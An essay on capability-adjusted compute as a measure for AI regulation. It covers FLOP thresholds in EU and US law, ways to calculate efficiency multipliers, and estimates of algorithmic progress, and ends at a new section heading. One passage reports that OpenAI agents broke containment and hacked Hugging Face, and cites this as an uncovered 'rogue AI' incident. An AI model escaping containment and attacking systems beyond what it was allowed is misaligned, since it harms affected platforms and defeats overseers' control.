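# Capability-adjusted compute as a measure of AI risk

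## What is capability-adjusted compute, and what is it meant to fix?

Capability-adjusted compute is a proposed measure for deciding which artificial intelligence (AI) models are powerful enough to need safety rules. It is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to make a model, multiplied by a factor. Depending on the proposal, the factor represents how efficiently the developer used those operations, how capable the finished model proved to be, or how hazardous the model's domain is.

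Governments already use the unadjusted count. In the European Union and California, developers take on legal duties, such as publishing their safety practices or reporting serious incidents, when they train a model with more than a set number of operations. But developers keep learning to build better models with the same number of operations, so a new model can outperform an older one trained with more operations and still fall below the threshold. Adjustment is meant to correct for this while still relying on a count of operations.

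### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on ordinary (floating-point) numbers. Engineers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, to describe a chip's speed. The FLOP figures in AI laws count operations, regardless of how long they take.

Developers spend FLOP on a language model at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to scaling up pretraining by a factor of 1,000,000. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts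 tasks and the training software rewards good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. Inference is running the finished model, including generating any text it uses to reason towards an answer.

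Training compute is the total FLOP spent on making the model. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. The computer first runs the text forward through the model, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about 4 more FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

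A model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) trained on 10¹³ tokens (10 trillion) uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it uses about 2N, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, per token. The model would have to process 3 × 10¹³ tokens before inference had used as much compute as pretraining.

### Where the legal lines are

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal or voluntary duty applies. The main legal thresholds are set at two values that differ by a factor of ten.

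| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; the duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

In Europe, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model does not pose such a risk.

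California's SB 53 applies to what it calls frontier models. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, puts the threshold at more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training. Post-training counts towards the total. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes two tiers of duties. A developer that meets only the compute test must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, these larger developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.

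*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's starts on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California's own rules may also become stricter. In recommendations announced on November 18, officials proposed mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It matters more which models a threshold covers as the duties become heavier.

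Lawmakers had practical reasons to pick compute. Developers can count it and have to budget for it, so they know roughly how much a model will use before training starts, when no one can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can also roughly check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would together perform the example model's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. A developer would find it hard to hide a cluster of that size, or to do the same work on a handful of machines.

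A FLOP count doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this problem within weeks of SB 53's passage. Outside analysts then believed that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek used less than that, although a US government testing centre had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Carnegie also warned that better algorithms could produce more capable and riskier models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's legislators had anticipated this kind of problem and required the state's Department of Technology to report every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need to change.

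Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not its successor.

### Three kinds of multiplier

Adjusted compute is the raw count times a multiplier:

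adjusted compute = multiplier × raw compute

Proposals differ in where the multiplier comes from. One kind measures training efficiency. Suppose the developer of the example model has cleaner data and a better design than its rivals had a few years ago. Evaluators compare its method with a fixed older one, the reference recipe, and find that the reference recipe would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to produce an equally good model. That larger figure is the model's effective compute. Dividing it by the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the developer really spent gives a compute multiplier of 4. On the raw count the example model sits below the European line of 10²⁵, and on the adjusted count it is well above. (Finding the multiplier takes a good deal of experiment, and the answer depends on the recipe chosen for comparison.)

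Another kind of adjustment starts from measured capability. Testers run the finished model through a set of benchmarks, and a rule converts its score into a factor. The factor doesn't depend on whether the developer reached that score through a clever architecture, long reinforcement learning or a trade secret, which is a big advantage for a regulator who cannot see inside the company. The drawback is that nobody knows the adjusted figure until the model exists, whereas one of the main advantages of raw compute is that it can be estimated before training.

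A third kind of multiplier, a risk weight, reflects how hazardous a model's domain is. A model for designing proteins or genomes may deserve scrutiny even if it is small and useless at conversation. Executive Order 14110 did something similar by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, which has the same effect as multiplying these models' compute by 1,000.

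Multiplying 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 4 gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ whatever the 4 stands for, but not all kinds of adjustment can safely be combined. A more efficient recipe produces a model with better scores, so a regulator who multiplied by 4 for efficiency and by another 4 for the scores would count one improvement twice. The example model would be rated at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost at California's threshold, even though the reference recipe could match it with a quarter of that compute. A risk weight is less likely to cause double counting, because the danger of a field does not depend on how efficiently someone trained a model for it.

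Multiplying a model's compute by 4 has the same effect as dividing the threshold by 4. If every model got the same multiplier, adjustment would be equivalent to lowering the threshold, so it adds something only when multipliers differ between models. For example, a start-up might train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an ordinary recipe, which has a multiplier of 1, while a leading laboratory uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a recipe four times as efficient, which has a multiplier of 4. A raw threshold of 10²⁶ misses both models, and a raw threshold of 10²⁵ catches both. After adjustment, the laboratory's model counts as 2 × 10²⁶ and the start-up's stays at 2 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 10²⁶ catches only the laboratory's model.

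### The Anthropic disclosure of December 2026

Until late 2026, the case that capable models were being trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP rested largely on outside estimates, because the leading laboratories keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that "Most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. The discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him.

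The fullest account of the post is a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish wrote that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms as well as more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much. He considers compute still essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, not just the size of a single training run.

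He also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ FLOP, as Anthropic has advised since June 2026. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. McCandlish thinks the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He admits he cannot see their data, but he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds. He acknowledged that publishing the information has a competitive disadvantage, but judged the issue important enough to accept it.

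SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model under the statute. If Anthropic's compute count matches the legal one, the law did not require it to publish reports for most of its 2026 Claude models, however capable they were.

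McCandlish's own example of the gap came from another company, OpenAI, whose agents had broken containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He wrote that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state decided the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. Compute could explain that decision, since under the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with models below the frontier line. However, the statute also defines reportable incidents by their nature, and a loss of control, for instance, counts if it causes death or injury. Pho's account of the decision does not settle whether compute was the reason, as McCandlish claims.

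McCandlish gave no compute figure for any individual model and did not name the ones that fell below the line. "Most" is a count of models, and Anthropic releases small models alongside its largest, so we can infer little from that word about the largest ones. His mention of frontier-pushing models is more informative, but the very strongest could still have exceeded the line. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates training runs from hardware and prices, read the statement that way in his reply to backslashN. He thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's top models, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. McCandlish's claim also covers only released models, so it does not apply to the three internal models from August, September and November 2026 for which Anthropic published performance data the same day, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*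 (2026).

He did not explain Anthropic's accounting method either. backslashN reports a later clarification on X that the figure includes post-training, which removes the largest doubt. It is still unclear whether an older model's compute counts again when a developer resumes its pretraining, or whether some of a large model's compute counts toward a small model trained on its outputs. Nesov suspects that Anthropic both resumes the pretraining of older models and trains small models on the outputs of large ones. A FLOP total also doesn't distinguish operations on 8-bit numbers from those on 16-bit numbers, although chips perform the 8-bit operations at least twice as fast. A model could fall on either side of 10²⁶ FLOP depending on such choices.

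I still expect the broad claim to hold, because it runs against the company's interest in lighter regulation and fits what Anthropic had said before.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quoted. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of its new releases were still below 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure makes Anthropic's engineers look good, and its comparison with competitors deserves the most caution.

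David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already attacked the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a draft federal bill from Anthropic treats models as frontier models. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, and he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By McCandlish's figure, given four days later, most of the year's Claude models were at less than a tenth of that. This weakens Sacks's claim about where the frontier lies, but not his concern about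 small companies. A single threshold low enough to cover an efficient laboratory will also cover less efficient firms with weaker models, and model-by-model multipliers would be useful in that case.

The disclosure also unsettled people who had hoped to verify international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN called it "really bad news" for such plans, which assume that dangerous models need more compute than anyone could assemble unnoticed. Nesov answered that whether it was bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He had overestimated Anthropic's runs, and now guesses that the Opus 4 series took the equivalent of about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, half his earlier figure. In his hypothetical example, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the training improvements of 2026 are worth a multiplier of about 3, a developer with those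 improvements could build an equally strong model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how one year's improvements could cut the compute needed for such a model from three times the Californian threshold to the threshold itself.

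## How is a compute multiplier calculated?

Nesov's multiplier of 3 for the training improvements of 2026 was a guess. To calculate one, an evaluator picks a result that the new training method and the reference recipe can both reach, and then finds how many FLOP each needs to reach it. The reference recipe's figure is the effective compute:

multiplier = effective compute ÷ raw compute

The multiplier is effective compute divided by raw compute, so multiplying it by raw compute gives an adjusted figure equal to effective compute. An evaluator who can estimate effective compute directly, for instance from test scores, needs the developer's FLOP count only to work out how efficient the developer is.

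Researchers have matched models by their pretraining loss, by benchmark scores converted into the FLOP of one well-documented model family, and by a capability index. These methods need very different data, only some of which are available outside the laboratories.

### From pretraining loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p over unseen text, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

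Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described the pattern in 2022 with a scaling law, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, write as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss. The term A/N^α is the error from having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the error from having limited text. Researchers find the constants A, B, α, β and E by fitting the formula to real training runs.

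A developer with a budget of C = 6ND FLOP can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. If the developer always picks the best split, both error terms shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the law reduces to one in compute alone:

L = E + G/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

G is another fitted constant. If α and β were both 0.1, γ would be 0.05, and each doubling of compute would cut the reducible loss by about 3.4%.

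To use the law, the evaluator trains the reference recipe at several sizes and fits the curve. The next step is to measure the new model's loss on the same held-out text and read off the curve how much compute the reference recipe would need to get there. Dividing that by the developer's actual compute gives the multiplier. There is a shortcut if the new recipe's reducible loss is a fraction r of the reference recipe's at equal compute:

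multiplier = r^(−1/γ)

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the new recipe has 5% lower reducible loss. Then r is 0.95, 1/γ is 20, and the multiplier is 0.95^−20, or about 2.8. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes it from below the European threshold to above it.

Raising a number to the power of 20 magnifies small errors. If the true reduction is 4%, the multiplier is 2.3, and if it is 6%, the multiplier is 3.4. An error of one percentage point in the loss comparison changes the multiplier by about a fifth. The slope of the curve matters even more. With a γ of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same 5% improvement gives a multiplier of only 1.7.

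Nobody can observe the irreducible loss, E, so the evaluator has to estimate it. The estimate hardly affects the multiplier as long as the reference runs cover the new model's range of losses, because fitting the curve with a different E also changes the exponent γ. If the reference recipe has a loss of 2.00 and the new recipe has 1.95 at the same compute, an E of 1.0 means a 5% cut in reducible loss, and a γ of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 2.8. An E of 1.5 means a 10% cut, but fitting the same runs then gives a steeper γ of about 0.1 and a multiplier of 2.9. The multiplier would jump to 8.2 only if γ stayed at 0.05. The choice of E can matter a great deal when the evaluator has to extend the curve far beyond the reference runs.

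Evaluators often have to extrapolate from smaller reference runs, because a reference run that matches a frontier model would cost more than the frontier model did. They also have to assume that a multiplier from small runs holds for large ones, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that estimated progress depends strongly on scale and on the choice of reference algorithm. Finally, they need loss figures, which leading laboratories rarely published before OpenAI and Anthropic released some in late 2026.

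### Two early estimates

The idea is older than modern chatbots. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, and they did not need a scaling law because they used a fixed target. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, retrained newer networks, mostly from public code, until each one matched AlexNet. They counted the compute as

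FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer epochs and half as many FLOP in each. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of roughly 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, made the same training 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

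A multiplier is uncertain because it can depend on choices that most engineers would consider minor. In Hernandez and Brown's paper, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44× if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 epochs, when it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. This made little difference to the networks' final accuracy, but it often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, because they reached AlexNet's level earlier.

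Hernandez and Brown also multiplied efficiency gains by raw compute. The compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold efficiency gain.

Their method only works for targets that the old network could reach. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the scaling law to get past this limit. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published results on three standard bodies of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). About 231 came with enough information to use. They did not try to measure each model's recipe. They assumed that parameters and tokens both become more valuable at a constant rate each year:

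N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates. They substituted these effective quantities for N and D in the scaling law and fitted a and b to the losses in their data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 6 months at constant raw compute.

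Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. In the one they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling different versions gave a median of 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5). The paper's summary gives about 8 months (range 2 to 22), which is equivalent to a yearly gain of 2.8× (range 1.5× to 64×). They left the irreducible loss out of most versions because they could not estimate it reliably from the data, and including it hardly changed the halving time.

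Extending the trend over the whole period from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. According to the paper, this figure should not be taken literally, because the data don't show a gain of even 10,000×.

The method gives every model published on the same day the same multiplier, which is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to adjust individual models. Anson Ho, the lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 that this assumption is clearly false, because some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, had argued that this error could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Even if the average is right, a multiplier based only on the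 date would just lower a threshold a little every month.

### From the benchmark scores of one family

Benchmark scores are much easier to get than losses, and they differ from model to model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed how to convert them into FLOP. It used the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

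The conversion depends on two regularities in these scores. First, a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A single combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Second, within a model family, the general score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The R² was above 0.9 in every family they checked (an R² of 1 would mean that all points lie exactly on the line). The lines differ in height and slope because some families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others.

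The evaluator next combines the three components into one score, P, using the weights that best predict performance on some task of interest. For the reference family, P follows a line:

P = w × log C + b

The constants w and b come from the family's own scores and its known training compute. For any other model, the evaluator takes its score and solves for the compute:

log C_eff = (P − b)/w

Ruan and colleagues picked Llama-2 as the reference family, so they measure a model by the number of FLOP that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. This is effective compute with Llama-2's training method as the reference recipe.

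Suppose the reference family scores 0 at 10²³ FLOP and 1 at 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival model scores 0.7, which the reference family would reach at 10²³·⁷, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the rival's developer used only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the multiplier is 2.5. An error of 0.1 in the score would move the multiplier to 2.0 or 3.2.

The evaluator needs compute figures for the reference family but not for the rival model, so the method works for models such as GPT-4, whose developer has kept its training compute secret. Its predictions were also fairly accurate. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations on 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, and used them to predict how 30 larger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions from the benchmark-based scale were much more accurate than those from raw FLOP. The team published forecasts in May 2024 and later checked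 them against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the forecasts did well. The team could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks) from the results of weaker models.

The reference line is short, though, because Llama-2 has only three sizes, and the largest took only about ten times as much compute as the smallest (8.4 × 10²² FLOP). A model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP uses more than a hundred times the compute at the end of the line, even before counting any gain in efficiency, and it would score close to 100% on many of the benchmarks from 2024. A regulator would need harder tests and a newer model family with more sizes and public compute figures.

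The multiplier also depends on the task. Programming scores had a large weight in predictions of how well models did as agents, so a model that is good at code and weak elsewhere gets more Llama-2 FLOP for agent work than for general knowledge. A rule about cyberattacks could use this, but every model would then have several multipliers.

### From a capability index

A benchmark is only informative for a short time. At first all models score near zero, and a year or two later the best ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one long scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They based it on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who took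 different exams.

Each model has a capability K, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(K − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the index. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal ability, but only over a narrower range.

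A computer program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The calculation doesn't use training compute, release date or developer.

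Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch AI anchors the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists September 2026 scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On November 4, the index moved to a Bayesian model with a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*. The Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each score instead of a single best fit, and Epoch AI now reports the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

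To get from the index to a multiplier, the evaluator has to bring compute back in. Ho and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute:

K = k × ln C + q

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and q is the quality of the recipe, including its data. They estimated k from families that Meta had trained with a constant recipe. With k known, the score and training compute of any other model give its q. The paper uses this to measure progress over time, but the same equation gives a multiplier for a single model:

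multiplier = e^((q − q_ref)/k)

where q_ref is the quality of the reference recipe. If two models took the same compute and one scores 0.3 units higher on the paper's scale (which has much larger units than the ECI), its multiplier relative to the other is e^(0.3/k).

The multiplier then depends on k, which is hard to measure. The paper had enough data to estimate it for three families of four models each, and got 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. With the average, 0.168, a lead of 0.3 units gives a multiplier of 6. The Llama 2 value would give 4.5, and the Llama 3.1 value would give 12. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low figure for Llama 3.1, but had no good reason to leave it out.

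GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the two models that a threshold would put in the wrong order, show that an index can rank two models clearly and still leave the multiplier between them uncertain by a factor of six. They score 2.09 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, with GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. If both had taken the same compute to train, the formula would give GPT-5 a multiplier of 28 relative to GPT-4.5, with a range from 16 to 106 across the three values of k. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute, which would raise the multiplier. But part of GPT-5's lead comes from inference compute, spent on the text it generates while reasoning, rather than from better training, so I would not put much weight on the 28.

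The index is also partly arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering both would roughly double its weight. A single number also hides differences between types of capability. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one with images. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in their own field. A regulator concerned about a small protein-design model would learn little from a general index and would need a risk weight or a separate test.

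### Anthropic's internal version

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card, or safety report, that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI uses the same equation as the public index but different data. The first version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Different settings of one model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, count as separate models.

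Few models and tests appear in both the internal and the external data, so the link between the two datasets is weak. Anthropic says AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Outsiders can use the same method, but they can't reproduce the result because they don't have the internal benchmarks.

Anthropic estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, gives these scores:

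| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

The intervals overlap almost entirely. They also extend much further upward than downward, probably because there are too few hard tests. If a model passes nearly every test, its ability could be slightly or far above the level they measure. Anthropic had already found in April that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made that model's score more uncertain.

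The average k from the Rosetta Stone paper gives a rough conversion of such an interval into FLOP. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points on the public index, using the two anchor models to translate the paper's units. If a point on Anthropic's version represents about the same increase in compute, which is uncertain, the interval for Mythos 5.1 covers a 15-fold range of effective compute. That range is wider than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

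Anthropic tracks how fast the AECI score rises from one model to the next, as a possible sign that AI is speeding up its own development. It does not use the AECI to calculate multipliers. With Mythos Preview, the rise became 1.86 to 4.3 times steeper, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this was probably a one-time jump. Each data update slightly changes all the scores, so a rule that relied on such an index would have to specify which version to use.

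Anthropic knows its own training compute, which is the remaining input to the formula, so it could use that figure and the AECI to calculate a multiplier for each of its models. Anyone outside the company would have to estimate the compute and use the public index.

### How fast efficiency is growing

A yearly growth rate is not the multiplier of any particular model. It describes how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result is falling, and lawmakers can use it to judge how soon a threshold will be out of date. The estimates for language models differ widely:

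| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, models from 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index and training compute | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at each capability level | 20× | 2× to 200× |
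| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The figure of 6× comes from the index method. Among frontier models, recipe quality q rose by 0.297 units a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The range again reflects uncertainty in k, because the Llama 2 slope gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 slope gives 20×.

Whitfill's and Scher's estimates are in a table that Anson Ho compiled for Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho's best guess of 10× is the most recent estimate and the only one that tries to account for all post-training, though Ho says it might change from day to day. Three of the five rows have Ho as lead author, so they are not independent.

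The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level on a public index, and measured how fast that amount fell. The median across levels was 16× a year, a weighted average was about 60×, and Scher's overall guess is 20×.

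A reader replied on the post's LessWrong page that the figure is high because of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. If the first model to reach a capability level wasted compute, the next one to reach it looks like a breakthrough. I find this a convincing criticism of treating 60× as a rate of invention. But the reason the required compute fell may not matter for a threshold, because a second developer can now reach the same capability with far less either way.

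Short gaps between releases can badly distort this method. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly trend continued for a year, the same performance would require 5¹² (about 244 million) times less compute.

Several other sources point to the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, cites a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× based on the prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×, but its source is a 2024 study that predates most reasoning models. Ho's newsletter compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute and does far better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The improvement works out to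 2× to 5× a year on this one test.

The public index allows a rough check. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 14 points correspond to 33 times more effective compute each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the raw compute of the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, so efficiency accounts for the remaining 6× to 7×. The check uses the same k as the Rosetta Stone paper, so it is not independent confirmation of that paper's result. It also counts gains from longer reasoning at inference as efficiency. But if the leading reasoning models' training compute grew more slowly than 5× a year, as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 suggests, efficiency must account for more.

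I think the most reasonable rate is between 3× and 10× a year, and the higher figure is more likely if post-training is included. The estimates above all date from February 2026 or earlier, so they miss most of the year in which McCandlish says better algorithms brought much of the gain.

The difference between 3× and 10× a year grows quickly. At 3× a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, still just above the European threshold. At 10× a year, it will take 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that threshold.

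## Which adjustments have companies and governments adopted or proposed?

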